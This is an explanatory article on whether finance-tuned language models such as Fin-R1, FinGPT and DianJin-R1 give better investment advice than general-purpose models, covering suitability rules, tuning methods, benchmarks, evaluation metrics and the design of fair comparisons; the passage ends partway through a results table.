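# Do finance-tuned language models give better investment advice than general-purpose ones?

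## What is a finance-tuned model, and what counts as investment advice?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen learn from text on many subjects. A finance-tuned model starts from a general-purpose model, called its base model, and is trained further on financial news, company reports, exam questions or sample answers. Whether this further training improves the model's replies to investors depends on what it changes in the model and on what a good reply has to contain.

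### What an adviser has to do

*Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates its finance-tuned model with the case of a Mr Chen, who has 500,000 yuan in savings and is considering a three-year bank deposit at 3.5% a year. The model's task, as his financial adviser, is to compare the deposit with a three-year government bond paying 4%, consider tax and a possible cut in interest rates, and make a recommendation. It correctly calculates that the deposit would grow to about 554,359 yuan and the bond would return 560,000, and that a 20% tax on deposit interest would widen the gap because the bond is exempt. It recommends the bond, as does the one-line answer key.

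A human adviser would first ask when Mr Chen needs the money and whether he has other savings or debts, which the question leaves out. If he has to pay for an apartment in eighteen months, he may have to sell the bond early, at a lower price if interest rates have risen. The adviser would use these facts to judge what kind of investment suits him before recommending one, then give the reasons in words he can follow, along with the risks and costs. Fin-R1's calculations are a small part of this work.

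Regulators use the term "suitability" for how well a recommendation fits a client. In the United States, Rule 2111 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. The broker must make a reasonable effort to learn the customer's investment profile, which includes age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, goals, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. Since 2020, a stricter federal standard, Regulation Best Interest, has replaced this rule for retail customers, and it also depends on the customer's profile.

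The European Union's main law on investment services, MiFID II, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments. A general remark that bonds look attractive is therefore not advice. Article 25 requires the firm to find out the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including tolerance for risk), and to recommend only what suits that client. Under the directive's accompanying rules, a firm that cannot get this information may not recommend anything. An EU firm that knew only the facts about Mr Chen given in the sample question could not advise him to buy the bond.

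### What financial tests usually measure

Most tests of "financial" language models don't test advice, because they involve no client. Many measure text analysis. Bloomberg, the financial data company, tested its 2023 model BloombergGPT on five public financial datasets and twelve internal tasks. Each internal task involved either judging whether a text was good or bad news or picking out names. *FinLoRA* (Wang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) assembled 19 datasets covering news sentiment, headlines, questions from analyst and accountant exams, and company accounts in XBRL, a computer-readable reporting format. None of the 19 requires the model to make a recommendation to a person.

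Trading tests measure whether buying and selling on a model's signals makes money, but a profitable signal can still be wrong for a retiree who cannot afford a bad year. The label "robo-advisor" doesn't guarantee that advice suits the user either. In *Data-centric FinGPT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) define a robo-advisor as a service that fits its advice to the user's risk tolerance and goals. In their demonstration, they ask the model to summarise news about Apple and suggest where the share price might go, without mentioning a user. They also write that FinGPT "does not offer direct financial advice."

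Exam questions supply every fact needed for the answer, so a model can score well even if it can't tell when one is missing. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by removing a premise from each of a set of exam-style questions in English and Chinese. In one version, the correct choice was "none of the above". Fin-R1 chose it 81% of the time, averaged over the two languages, against 47% to 61% for five general-purpose models. It also named the missing premise in a little over 40% of cases. XuanYuan3, a finance-tuned model ten times its size, chose correctly about as often as Fin-R1 in English but named the missing premise only 8% of the time.

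The test cannot show that financial training made Fin-R1 more cautious, because it did not include Fin-R1's base model. GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model with no financial tuning, picked the right option even more often than Fin-R1 (87%), though its explanations were much worse. Turning down four options is also weaker evidence of caution than asking Mr Chen when he needs his money.

### How to specialise a model

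The most expensive way to build a finance-tuned model is to train it from scratch. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) did this in *BloombergGPT*, training a model with 50 billion parameters. They collected 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text, so finance made up just over half. Most of the financial text, 298 billion tokens, came from web pages, while company filings supplied 14 billion and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis 5 billion. Training ran for about 53 days on 512 processors and ended after 569 billion tokens, when the model had stopped improving on text held back for checking.

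Such a model learns all its weights from the training mixture. That could give an adviser wide knowledge of companies, products and market language, but BloombergGPT's knowledge ends in July 2022, the date of its last training documents. The model is now mostly of historical interest. It also has no base model, so nobody can run a matched comparison, which tests a tuned model against its own base model under the same conditions.

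Continued pretraining costs less than training a financial model from scratch. It takes a finished general-purpose model and resumes next-word prediction on a large body of financial text. This shifts the weights towards the field's vocabulary and facts, and the model may learn the wording of rulebooks and product documents, which an adviser needs. But it trains the model to continue documents, and documents such as prospectuses rarely show an adviser questioning a client. The model may also lose some of its general ability.

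Instruction tuning works on behaviour more directly. The training data are requests paired with good answers, and training adjusts the weights to make each good answer more probable given its request. Of all the methods, this one could improve advice most directly, since the sample answers could show an adviser asking about debts, matching a fund to a goal and warning of losses. InvestLM, an academic model from 2023, was an early attempt to train a model on investment questions in this way. What the model learns depends on the examples, though. More than half of the 60,091 examples used to train Fin-R1 concern basic business knowledge, such as regulatory compliance and writing financial text. The rest include sentiment labels, explanations of financial terms, calculations, entrance-exam questions and trading code.

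DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general-purpose model, wrote the reasoning and answers in those examples, and Qwen2.5-72B, another general-purpose model, filtered out the weak ones. *DianJin-R1* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used DeepSeek-R1 to write most of its reasoning examples. These financial models are therefore trained partly to reason before answering, as the larger model does. The 32-billion-parameter version of DianJin-R1 rose from 81.0% to 88.2% on MATH-500, a general mathematics test, with no general mathematics in its training data. A gain after financial tuning may therefore come partly from better general reasoning.

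Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes tuning cheap. It leaves the base model's weights alone and places small trainable matrices beside them. As Wang and colleagues set it out, an input *x* that used to give *W₀x* now gives

*y = W₀x + γBAx*

where *W₀* is the original weight matrix, *A* and *B* are two thin matrices that training adjusts, and *γ* is a scaling factor. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that *A* has eight rows and *B* eight columns, the two added matrices hold 65,536 between them. The file of added weights that FinGPT published for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes up 12.6 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the base model. LoRA brings nothing to advice beyond what the training examples contain. What it does offer is a price that a small firm can pay, and a clean matched comparison, because removing the added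 matrices gives back the base model.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually follows instruction tuning. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 both use a method called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer earns one point for the required format and one for agreeing with the answer key. The method then compares each answer with its group:

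*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s*

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for one answer, *r̄* is the group's average and *s* is its standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers, all in the right format, and two are correct. The correct ones get 2 points and the others get 1, so the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. When Liu and colleagues tried this step on Fin-R1's base model without instruction tuning first, the model often produced incoherent text.

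This could plausibly make an adviser more careful with compound interest, fees and tax. But it needs an answer key, and good advice seldom has one. Fin-R1's reinforcement learning used only objective questions, and DianJin-R1's used 4,096 multiple-choice exam questions. If a trainer scored Mr Chen's question this way, a reply that first asked about his plans for the money would score zero for accuracy.

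### The models that recur

Four finance-tuned models, or families of models, turn up repeatedly in the comparisons.

| Model | Maker | Base model | Parameters | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT | AI4Finance Foundation and US university researchers | Llama 2, ChatGLM2, later Llama 3 | 7 to 8 billion (Llama versions) | 2023 onward |
| XuanYuan3-70B | Du Xiaoman, a Chinese financial technology company | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 2024 |
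| Fin-R1 | Shanghai University of Finance and Economics | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 2025 |
| DianJin-R1 | Alibaba Cloud and Soochow University | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 7 and 32 billion | 2025 |

FinGPT is a toolkit that includes many models, so a score for "FinGPT" means little unless we know which version earned it. The FinGPT model card for a widely available Llama 2 version lists demonstration tasks involving sentiment, relations between companies, headlines and names. XuanYuan3 had further training and financial instruction tuning for work such as analysing long reports and regulatory compliance.

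DianJin-R1 has the training data closest to an adviser's conduct. The data includes exam questions, arithmetic on company reports, and 1,800 real customer-service conversations from a Chinese financial business, each labelled for whether the agent broke the rules. Spotting someone else's violation is a different skill from following the rules, but these conversations do show agents dealing with customers.

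### The case for tuning and the case against

People who favour tuning usually start with financial language. The FinGPT paper gives the example of a layoff, which most readers take as bad news but investors may welcome. Wang and colleagues show that Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong accounting tag for a $2 billion holding because it matched on keywords, and chose the right one after tuning. Supporters also argue that rules differ by country and product, and that a firm may want its own procedures built into the model. Both arguments are sound for the tasks in question, but it is less obvious how they apply to a conversation with Mr Chen, whose case depends on ordinary facts about his life.

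The FinGPT paper puts the cost of tuning its model at as little as $262, compared with an estimated $2.67 million to train BloombergGPT. This is a strong argument against training a model from scratch, but not against using a general-purpose model as it is, which adds no training cost.

The argument against tuning is that general-purpose models are already trained on a great deal of financial text and keep improving, while a tuned model is still built on an ageing base model. Zhu and colleagues compared DianJin-R1 with GPT-4o in April 2025. Ten months later, Dai and colleagues were testing the same 32-billion-parameter model alongside GPT-5.2. Prices and tax rules also change faster than anyone retrains a model. Retrieval, which puts current documents in the prompt without changing the weights, may handle those changes better than tuning.

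On complete English exam questions in *RealFin*, the five general-purpose models scored between 74% and 81%, while XuanYuan3, the best of the five finance-tuned models in the main comparison, scored 58%. Dai and colleagues suggest that general training text may already cover these topics. The tuned models were mostly far smaller, so the gap does not mean that tuning hurt them. The gap was wider in Chinese, at 69% to 81% against 3% to 11%, but it probably does not reflect knowledge of finance, because every model the researchers ran on their own machines, including GPT-OSS-120B, scored below 14%, and every model they reached through its maker's online service scored above 69%.

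Privacy is perhaps the best practical reason for a small finance-tuned model. A bank that cannot send client records to an outside company can run Fin-R1 on a single consumer graphics card. This is strictly a reason to run a model in-house rather than to tune one, since Dai and colleagues also ran the general-purpose GPT-OSS-120B on one data-centre processor. But a bank with modest hardware must choose between a small tuned model and the same model untuned, and a matched comparison is the right evidence for that choice. A saver at home can use the largest general-purpose model on the market, and will care more about which system gives the better answer than about the effect of tuning.

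## How is advice quality measured, and what makes a comparison fair?

Two competent advisers could properly recommend different portfolios to the same client. As Ross and Lo (2026) point out in *One Size Fits None*, the best portfolio depends on assumptions about future returns and risk aversion, which experts dispute. Researchers therefore measure things that usually go with good advice, such as an expert's approval or a fair return for the risk. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, so "better advice" means little unless we know which measure was used.

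### Ratings by experts and by other models

The most direct way to measure advice quality is to ask professionals. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 finance and law professionals for *PRBench*, who wrote 600 finance tasks based on their own work and their clients' questions. For each task, the professional wrote 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, each weighted between −10 and +10. Suppose a task had just three criteria: 9 points for asking when the client needs the money, 4 for mentioning tax, and −8 for promising a return. A reply that only mentions tax and promises a return would score −4 out of a possible 13.

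Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but agreed less often on whether a given reply met them. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

where *pₒ* is the share of marks on which two people agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. On 101 tasks, the kappa between two experts was 0.589. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, that means they agreed on about 79% of the marks. This was on narrow criteria, written so that most readers would agree, and experts would probably differ more over whether a whole reply was good advice. The tasks also lean towards professional work, since 74% of the finance questions came from the standpoint of an expert user and only 26% from someone like Mr Chen.

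Experts are expensive, so most tests use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers against written criteria. The evidence that these judges agree with people is fairly good. Akyürek and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.605), though Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse (0.535). In *ICBCBench* (2026), experts and judges ranked long financial reports, and the rank correlation was 0.638 between experts and 0.643 between experts and judges. On personalised advice, judges in *Fund2Persona* (2026) preferred the same reply as people in 78.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. That figure comes from a pilot in which 15 people, five of them finance professionals, compared ten pairs each.

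Some of the validation of judges is weaker than it looks. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) supports its judges with kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 from three finance professionals who reviewed the judges' work. These kappas measure how much the professionals agreed with one another, so they could be high even if all three thought the judges were wrong. *ICBCBench* credits its judges with "super-human scoring stability", but a judge could score consistently and still be wrong, for example by always preferring the longer reply.

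Differences in reply length could make a comparison between finance-tuned and general-purpose models unfair. In *PRBench*, some models wrote nearly twice as much as the best performers, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. A model tuned on short exam answers could lose marks for brevity alone. The choice of judge also matters. When Ross and Lo had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the same explanations of portfolios, agreement between the two judges (kappa) was only 0.44 to 0.58. ShiJianBench, a test with simulated investors, also depends on a judge.

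### Sensitivity to the client's facts

A judge who reads one reply can't tell whether the model would have written the same thing to somebody else. Ross and Lo tested this directly. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income and savings were almost uncorrelated, and had four GPT models build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the portfolios from the client's facts, and calculated what share of the predictive weight each fact carried. To summarise the result they squared the shares and added them up:

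*FC = Σ sⱼ²*

This concentration score is 0.2 if five facts about the client matter equally, and 0.65 if risk tolerance carries 80% of the weight and the other four facts carry 5% each. The score for GPT-4o's allocation to shares was 0.78. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight and income carried hardly any, although GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly.

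This is strong evidence of a failing that can't be seen in single replies, because suitability rules require the adviser to consider much more than risk tolerance. Passing the test is weaker evidence of suitable advice, because a model that put older clients with short horizons into riskier funds would still score well for using their age and horizon.

### Return, risk and the client's tolerance for it

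Investors often judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above cash by the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns):

*S = (μ − r) / σ*

where *μ* is the portfolio's expected return, *r* is the return on cash and *σ* is the volatility. Suppose portfolio A returns 7% a year with 14% volatility, portfolio B returns 5% with 7%, and cash pays 2%. A's ratio is 5/14, or 0.36, and B's is 3/7, or 0.43. B wins for every client, because nothing about the client enters the formula.

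Mean-variance utility, which comes from the portfolio theory that Harry Markowitz began in 1952, does include the client:

*U = μ − (γ/2)σ²*

Here *γ* is the client's aversion to risk, and a higher *γ* means a larger deduction for the same variance.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| Volatility | 14% | 7% | 0% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.36 | 0.43 | none |
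| Utility for a client with γ = 2 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Utility for a client with γ = 6 | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.020 |

A is better for the first client and B for the second, who would be better off in cash than in A. The preference switches at a *γ* of about 2.7. A model that recommends A to the first client and B to the second gives both good advice, but a test based on the Sharpe ratio would count the first recommendation as a mistake.

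There is still a good argument for the Sharpe ratio, but it suits a fund manager better than Mr Chen because it depends on borrowing. An investor who could borrow at 2% could double a holding of B and expect 8% with 14% volatility, which beats A at the same risk. Few savers can borrow at the rate they earn on cash, and an adviser would rarely suggest borrowing to invest.

Both formulas need expected returns, which nobody knows, so tests use past returns instead. If each year is independent, a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 estimated from ten years of returns has a standard error of about 0.3, several times the gap between A and B. The model may also have seen the outcomes during training, a problem known as look-ahead bias. Utility also needs a value of *γ* for each client, which researchers have to estimate from what the client says or does. Errors in that estimate make uNDCG, a score that ranks recommendations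 by the client's utility, less reliable.

### Distance from a calculated optimum

Once a tester fixes the goal and the data, some portfolio problems do have a right answer. Cho and Kim (2026), in *Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, used this to generate 9,500 multiple-choice questions. Each gives a goal, a list of funds and a period, and offers four portfolios. A computer finds the best one by solving a problem such as

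*minimise wᵀΣw, subject to wᵀμ ≥ μ₀, with weights that add up to 1 and none below 0*

where *w* holds the share of money in each fund, *Σ* describes how the funds' returns vary together, *μ* holds their expected returns and *μ₀* is the lowest acceptable return. Some questions add limits, such as at least 10% in every fund. The three wrong options are portfolios at a chosen distance from the best one, so the tester controls the difficulty.

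| Goal | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance | 91.7% | 67.9% | 46.8% |
| Highest return | 68.4% | 79.3% | 28.5% |
| Smallest fall from peak to trough | 73.7% | 56.2% | 40.4% |
| Smallest average loss in the worst cases | 42.7% | 39.7% | 16.6% |
| Highest Sharpe ratio | 10.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |

These models date from 2024, so their accuracies are out of date, but the last row is still useful for understanding the method. Guessing would score about 25%, so scores of 10% and 1% suggest that something drew the models towards particular wrong options. Cho and Kim think the models struggled to weigh return and risk together, and noticed that Gemini often picked the portfolio with the higher return. The way the wrong options were constructed may also have contributed. It does affect the other scores. GPT-4o found the lowest-variance portfolio 74% of the time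 when the wrong options were closest to it and every time when they were farthest away.

The right answer in this benchmark also depends on how the funds performed over the stated period, so it can be known only in hindsight. The question also states the goal, so the benchmark can test whether a model understands diversification, which an adviser needs, but not whether it would pick a sensible goal for Mr Chen.

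For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults write requests for advice on spending and investing, and gave these to GPT-5.2. They then simulated people who follow the advice every year from age 22 to 89, and compared them with an economic model that calculates the best choices given uncertain pay, job losses and market returns. The advice broadly followed the theory, with most of the risky money in diversified funds and less in shares after about 45. It departed from the theory after a job loss, when income fell by roughly half and the recommended spending fell about as much, even though the simulated people had savings to draw on.

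Measuring how far advice is from an economic model's optimum comes closer to testing real advice than a four-option question does, but the optimum depends on what the model assumes about people. To reproduce GPT-5.2's advice, Choukhmane and colleagues had to assume unusually patient people, who value next year's spending 3.4% more than this year's. Distance from the optimum can't show whether this advice tells people to save too much. The researchers suggest it could be sensible if people usually save less than an adviser tells them to.

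### What clients buy and how they rate the adviser

Another approach is to judge advice by what clients choose to buy. *FAR-Trans* (Sanz-Cruzado, Droukas and McCreadie, 2024) published the trades of 29,090 customers of a large European financial institution between 2018 and 2022, and used them to test 11 recommendation algorithms, none of them a language model. On each of 61 dates, every algorithm ranked the available investments. The researchers then checked how many of each algorithm's top ten each customer bought in the next six months, giving more credit for purchases near the top of the list. They also calculated how much money the ten would have made.

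The algorithm that best predicted customers' purchases scored 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its picks earned 0.04% a month, against a market average of 0.79%. The most profitable algorithm's picks earned 2.59% a month, but it scored 0.02 at predicting purchases, barely above the 0.01 for random picks. A related study, *On Transaction-Based Metrics as a Proxy for Profitability of Financial Asset Recommendations* (Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues), found no correlation between how well algorithms predicted purchases and how profitable their picks were. One reason is that a dozen popular investments made up more than half of all trades, so an algorithm could predict purchases well by recommending those. The customers' own investments averaged 0.18% a month.

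*Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations* (2025) scores a language model separately on investments that clients bought, investments that made money, and investments that did both. The combined score is stricter, but it doesn't measure suitability, because a retiree can buy a risky share on bad advice and make money by luck.

Clients' ratings of an adviser do not reliably measure the quality of its advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 64 volunteers each play an investor described in a short story. The volunteers discussed four shares with an adviser built on Llama 3.1 8B and then ranked the shares, and the researchers compared each ranking with one based on an expert's scores. The average correlation with the expert's ranking was 0.31 when the adviser used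 what it had learned about the investor and 0.11 when it did not. Yet the volunteers rated the two versions of the adviser nearly the same, with a clear difference only in the rating for the information provided.

In a second comparison, the volunteers were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one (5.5 against 4.9 out of 7), but their rankings agreed less with the expert's after they talked to the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26). With about 30 people in each comparison, the difference in rankings could be due to chance. Even so, a satisfaction survey looks like a poor way to judge which model advises better.

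### Asking the same client twice

Any measure of fit depends on what the client says, and a client's answers can change. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, October 2026) tested how this affects recommendations. It used a US government survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from none to substantial. 41% gave a different answer the second time.

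The researchers took 800 of the households and wrote two profiles for each. Both gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, and differed only in the risk answer. Seven models from five providers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then recommended a percentage to hold in stocks.

Changing the risk answer moved the recommendation by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. That average includes households whose answer stayed the same; among those whose answer changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points. Sending an identical prompt twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so most of the movement came from the risk answer. Rewording the prompt in three ways changed the size of the movement by at most 2.5 points.

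The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people may really have become more cautious. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 171 people from a study in Basel and Berlin, who had rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The swing was about the same: 11.2 to 17.7 points.

Some movement is right, because a changed answer does carry information. To estimate how much, the researchers used a standard formula for unreliable measurements:

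*λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two answers, 0.47, and *R²* is the share of the variation in answers that the client's other facts predict, 0.21. The result is 0.33, which means that when an answer moves by one level, the best estimate of the client's attitude should move by a third of a level. The recommendations moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this standard implies. This multiple is less certain than the swing itself because it treats the difference between the two answers as noise and assumes that a model told "this answer is very reliable" treats the answer as it would the client's true attitude. If the real reliability were 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right and the other six models would move 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should.

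These swings limit any ranking of models by how well their advice fits clients. Suppose a test lists a client as willing to take average risk, and scores models by how closely they match a portfolio designed for that answer. The model that follows the answer most closely scores highest, but if the client picks "no risk" the next time, that model's advice also changes the most, perhaps towards a portfolio the client never needed. Testing more clients doesn't fix this, because the test favours the same kind of model every time. Ranking models only by how little their advice changes would be no better, because a model that told everyone to hold 50% in stocks would come first.

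The same model can also give different advice each time it is asked. When Choukhmane and colleagues put each request to GPT-5.2 five times, the recommended share of stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 points. This is more than Bakshi and colleagues found, probably because they asked for a single number, while GPT-5.2 wrote out its advice, as it would for a client, and a second model extracted the figures. At that level of variation, two replies from the same model would typically differ by about 7 points, so a 5-point difference between two models on one client could easily be due to chance. Averaging over repeated runs and many clients reduces this kind of noise.

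The most useful finding in the audit is that mistaken risk answers distort advice much less when the adviser asks about them first. In a scripted test, a one-level change in the risk answer moved the recommendation by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client explained that it was a mistake, the move shrank to 1.9 points. The models still responded fully when the client confirmed the change. Warning the models that the answer was unreliable worked much less well, and it raised the recommended stock share for people who wanted no risk from 4% to 22%. Real clients will be less clear than a script, but a model can't earn credit for asking in a test that allows only one reply.

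### What a fair comparison holds constant

Even with a good measure, researchers can credit tuning with an effect that has another cause. Suppose they compare a finance-tuned model of 7 billion parameters with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available. The scores in this table are invented.

| | No financial tuning | Financial tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (7 billion parameters) | not tested | 50 |
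| Frontier model | 75 | not tested |

The tuned model scored 50 and the frontier model scored 75. If the tuned model's base model would have scored 40, tuning added 10 points, but the frontier model's other advantages outweighed that gain. If the base model would have scored 58, tuning lowered the score by 8 points. The published result is the same in both cases, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the effect of tuning.

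A matched comparison fills in the top left cell. For Fin-R1, that means testing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which controls for size, base model and release date. Release date matters because Akyürek and colleagues found that newer models scored consistently higher on professional questions, so a tuned model from 2024 starts behind a general-purpose model from 2026, whatever its training. The bottom right cell, a tuned frontier model, is harder to fill because few outsiders can tune one. A gain at 7 billion parameters may not carry over to a model whose training already covered most of the material. DianJin-R1 helps a little because it comes in two sizes, each with a known base model.

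The tester has to control the remaining conditions:

- **Prompt format.** When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced people's own requests with a detailed, structured prompt, GPT-5.2's advice no longer implied the unusual patience described above. A tuned model may also do best with the format used in its training, so a fair test tries several wordings on both models.
- **Reasoning budget.** Akyürek and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its high setting and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice the thinking allowance of Claude Opus 4.1. Choukhmane and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at its low setting, to resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT. Each choice is defensible, but scores from different settings aren't comparable. The problem can arise even in a matched comparison, if tuning has taught one model to reason at length and the base model answers at once.
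- **Language.** Both models should answer the same questions in the same language, on the same software. The Chinese scores that Dai and colleagues reported are a reminder of how much the software may matter.
- **Access to data.** Web search raised the scores of o3 and Grok 4 Fast in *PRBench*. In Ross and Lo's study, it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more diversified but also more alike from client to client. Either both models get the search tool or neither does.

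A matched comparison of one tuned model with one base model can still mislead, because tuning involves chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned copies of the same small models five times on the same general-purpose data, changing only the random seed, which fixes the order of the examples and other random choices. They measured how often each copy complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, one copy scored 0.73 and another 0.82. That test did not involve investment advice, but the same randomness affects any tuning run, so a finance-tuned model's five-point gain over its base may be due to chance. Developers usually release a single version, so outsiders can't easily check.

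Finally, even a repeatable gain over the base model may come from practice at general reasoning rather than from the financial material, as DianJin-R1's gain in mathematics suggests. To separate the two, researchers need a third model, tuned from the same base on the same number of reasoning examples about general subjects. If its advice improved as much as the finance-tuned model's, the financial material would have contributed little to the gain. Fraser and colleagues used a similar control when they tuned a model on its own answers to the training questions. Harmful replies rose much less than when the model was tuned on answers written by people, which suggests that the new material caused more of the change than tuning itself did.

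## Do finance-tuned advisers lead simulated investors to better outcomes?

*ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates investors and takes each one through the same five years of market history with every adviser in turn. This shows how the same client does with different advisers, which a long trial with real clients can't show. The advisers included two finance-tuned models, Fin-R1 and FinGPT-MT, and three general-purpose models, DeepSeek V4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.

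The two finance-tuned models ranked lowest of the five. Their clients also had worse returns and losses than clients of a simple program that gave market and account information but no recommendations. This is much stronger evidence against these two advisers than against finance tuning, because Gong and colleagues did not test either adviser's base model.

### How the simulated investor works

Four language-model agents make up each investor. Sentinel tries to protect capital, Hedonist looks for gains, Socialite follows what other people are doing, and Executive makes the final decision. On each trading day they look at different parts of the same information: Sentinel gets recent falls and volatility, for example, while Hedonist gets momentum and missed opportunities. Each agent gives a probability to every possible action, such as buying, selling, holding or consulting the adviser, and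 states how confident it is. The agents then criticise one another's reasoning and revise their proposals, and Executive combines them:

*q(a) ∝ Σ wₖ αₖ qₖ(a)*

Here *qₖ(a)* is the probability that agent *k* gives to action *a*, *αₖ* is its confidence, and *wₖ* is its weight, which depends on how the investor thinks of the money at stake. Suppose Sentinel and Hedonist have equal weights and disagree. Sentinel, with a confidence of 0.9, gives 80% to selling and 20% to buying. Hedonist, with a confidence of 0.5, gives 10% to selling and 90% to buying. Selling gets 0.77 and buying 0.63, so the investor leans towards selling by 55% to 45%. Such strong disagreement makes the investor more likely to hold or to consult the adviser.

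The adviser receives the conversation so far, a summary of the market and the account, and the investor's risk profile, financial literacy and wealth. It does not receive the investor's beliefs, but its reply changes them. Each new belief is a weighted average of the old one and what the simulator extracts from the adviser's message. The simulated investors also store past trades and their results. Their moods change daily, while slower traits such as risk aversion change only at periodic reviews, so one conversation can affect trades much later.

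Gong and colleagues adjusted the simulator to match the records of 80% of 7,199 real users in the Chinese fund market, then checked it against the rest. The check compared portfolio risk, how much more often people bought on the best 5% of market days, and how much more often they sold on the worst 5%. The simulator scored 0.884 out of 1, but half of that score is GPT-4o's rating of how realistic the simulated investors' conversation was. The score for trading behaviour alone works out at 0.80.

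None of these measures covers how people respond to an adviser. A simulator can match when people buy and sell and still be wrong about how much a message would change their minds, so the size of the advice's effect is largely an assumption built into the simulator. This is the most serious weakness in the design, because the benchmark is meant to measure that effect.

### The paired runs

The test used 27 simulated investors, one for each combination of three risk profiles, three levels of financial literacy and three levels of wealth. They all started with only cash on 19 February 2021 and could choose from about 2,000 Chinese mutual funds until 31 January 2026. The final averages weight the risk profiles by their share of the real users, which is 5% conservative, 53% balanced and 42% aggressive. A saver like Mr Chen would probably count as conservative, so the results depend very little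 on clients like him.

The researchers also left out funds without enough history over the period and favoured heavily traded ones. Funds that closed early are therefore likely to be missing, which may overstate the results of any adviser that keeps its clients invested.

Each run with an adviser has a matching run with the same investor and market but no adviser. In one published example, a conservative investor with 200,000 yuan has 65% of it in funds, wants to hold 60% in cash, and worries that prices will rise as soon as he sells. The adviser suggests selling in two steps over two days and names the funds to reduce first. The investor sells 25,000 yuan of funds that day, but does nothing in the matching run. Adding up such differences over five years gives the effect of the advice, at least within the simulation.

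The total score combines three parts:

*S = 0.7 S_I + 0.2 S_B + 0.1 S_C*

*S_I* measures investor outcomes relative to the twin. Higher returns count for 60% of it and a smaller maximum fall from peak to trough for 40%. *S_B* measures value to the business, based on whether investors follow the advice, are satisfied with it and stay, and on how much money they deposit and for how long. *S_C* is GPT-4o's score for the content of the replies, with 30% for accuracy and 70% for personalisation. The weights are the average of two sets, one from the investor's point of view and one from the platform's.

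An adviser scores zero overall if GPT-4o finds a single serious violation in any conversation, such as guaranteeing a return, inventing facts or pressing a client to invest all their remaining cash. GPT-4o found none, but it could have missed some, since its agreement with human experts on compliance was imperfect (a weighted kappa of 0.80, which counts large disagreements more heavily). Unlike the users in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, the investors also weren't trying to trick the adviser into breaking the rules.

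### Investor outcomes, business value and content

Gong and colleagues also tested three advisers that follow fixed rules. The neutral one gives only information. The prudent one adds general warnings, for example about diversification and holding enough cash. The personalised one applies suitability and risk rules to the same client facts that the language models receive.

| Adviser | Total | Investor outcomes | Content | Business value |
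|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 63.01 | 64.09 | 80.98 | 50.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.68 | 64.08 | 76.69 | 50.75 |
| GPT-5 | 61.77 | 64.10 | 68.17 | 50.43 |
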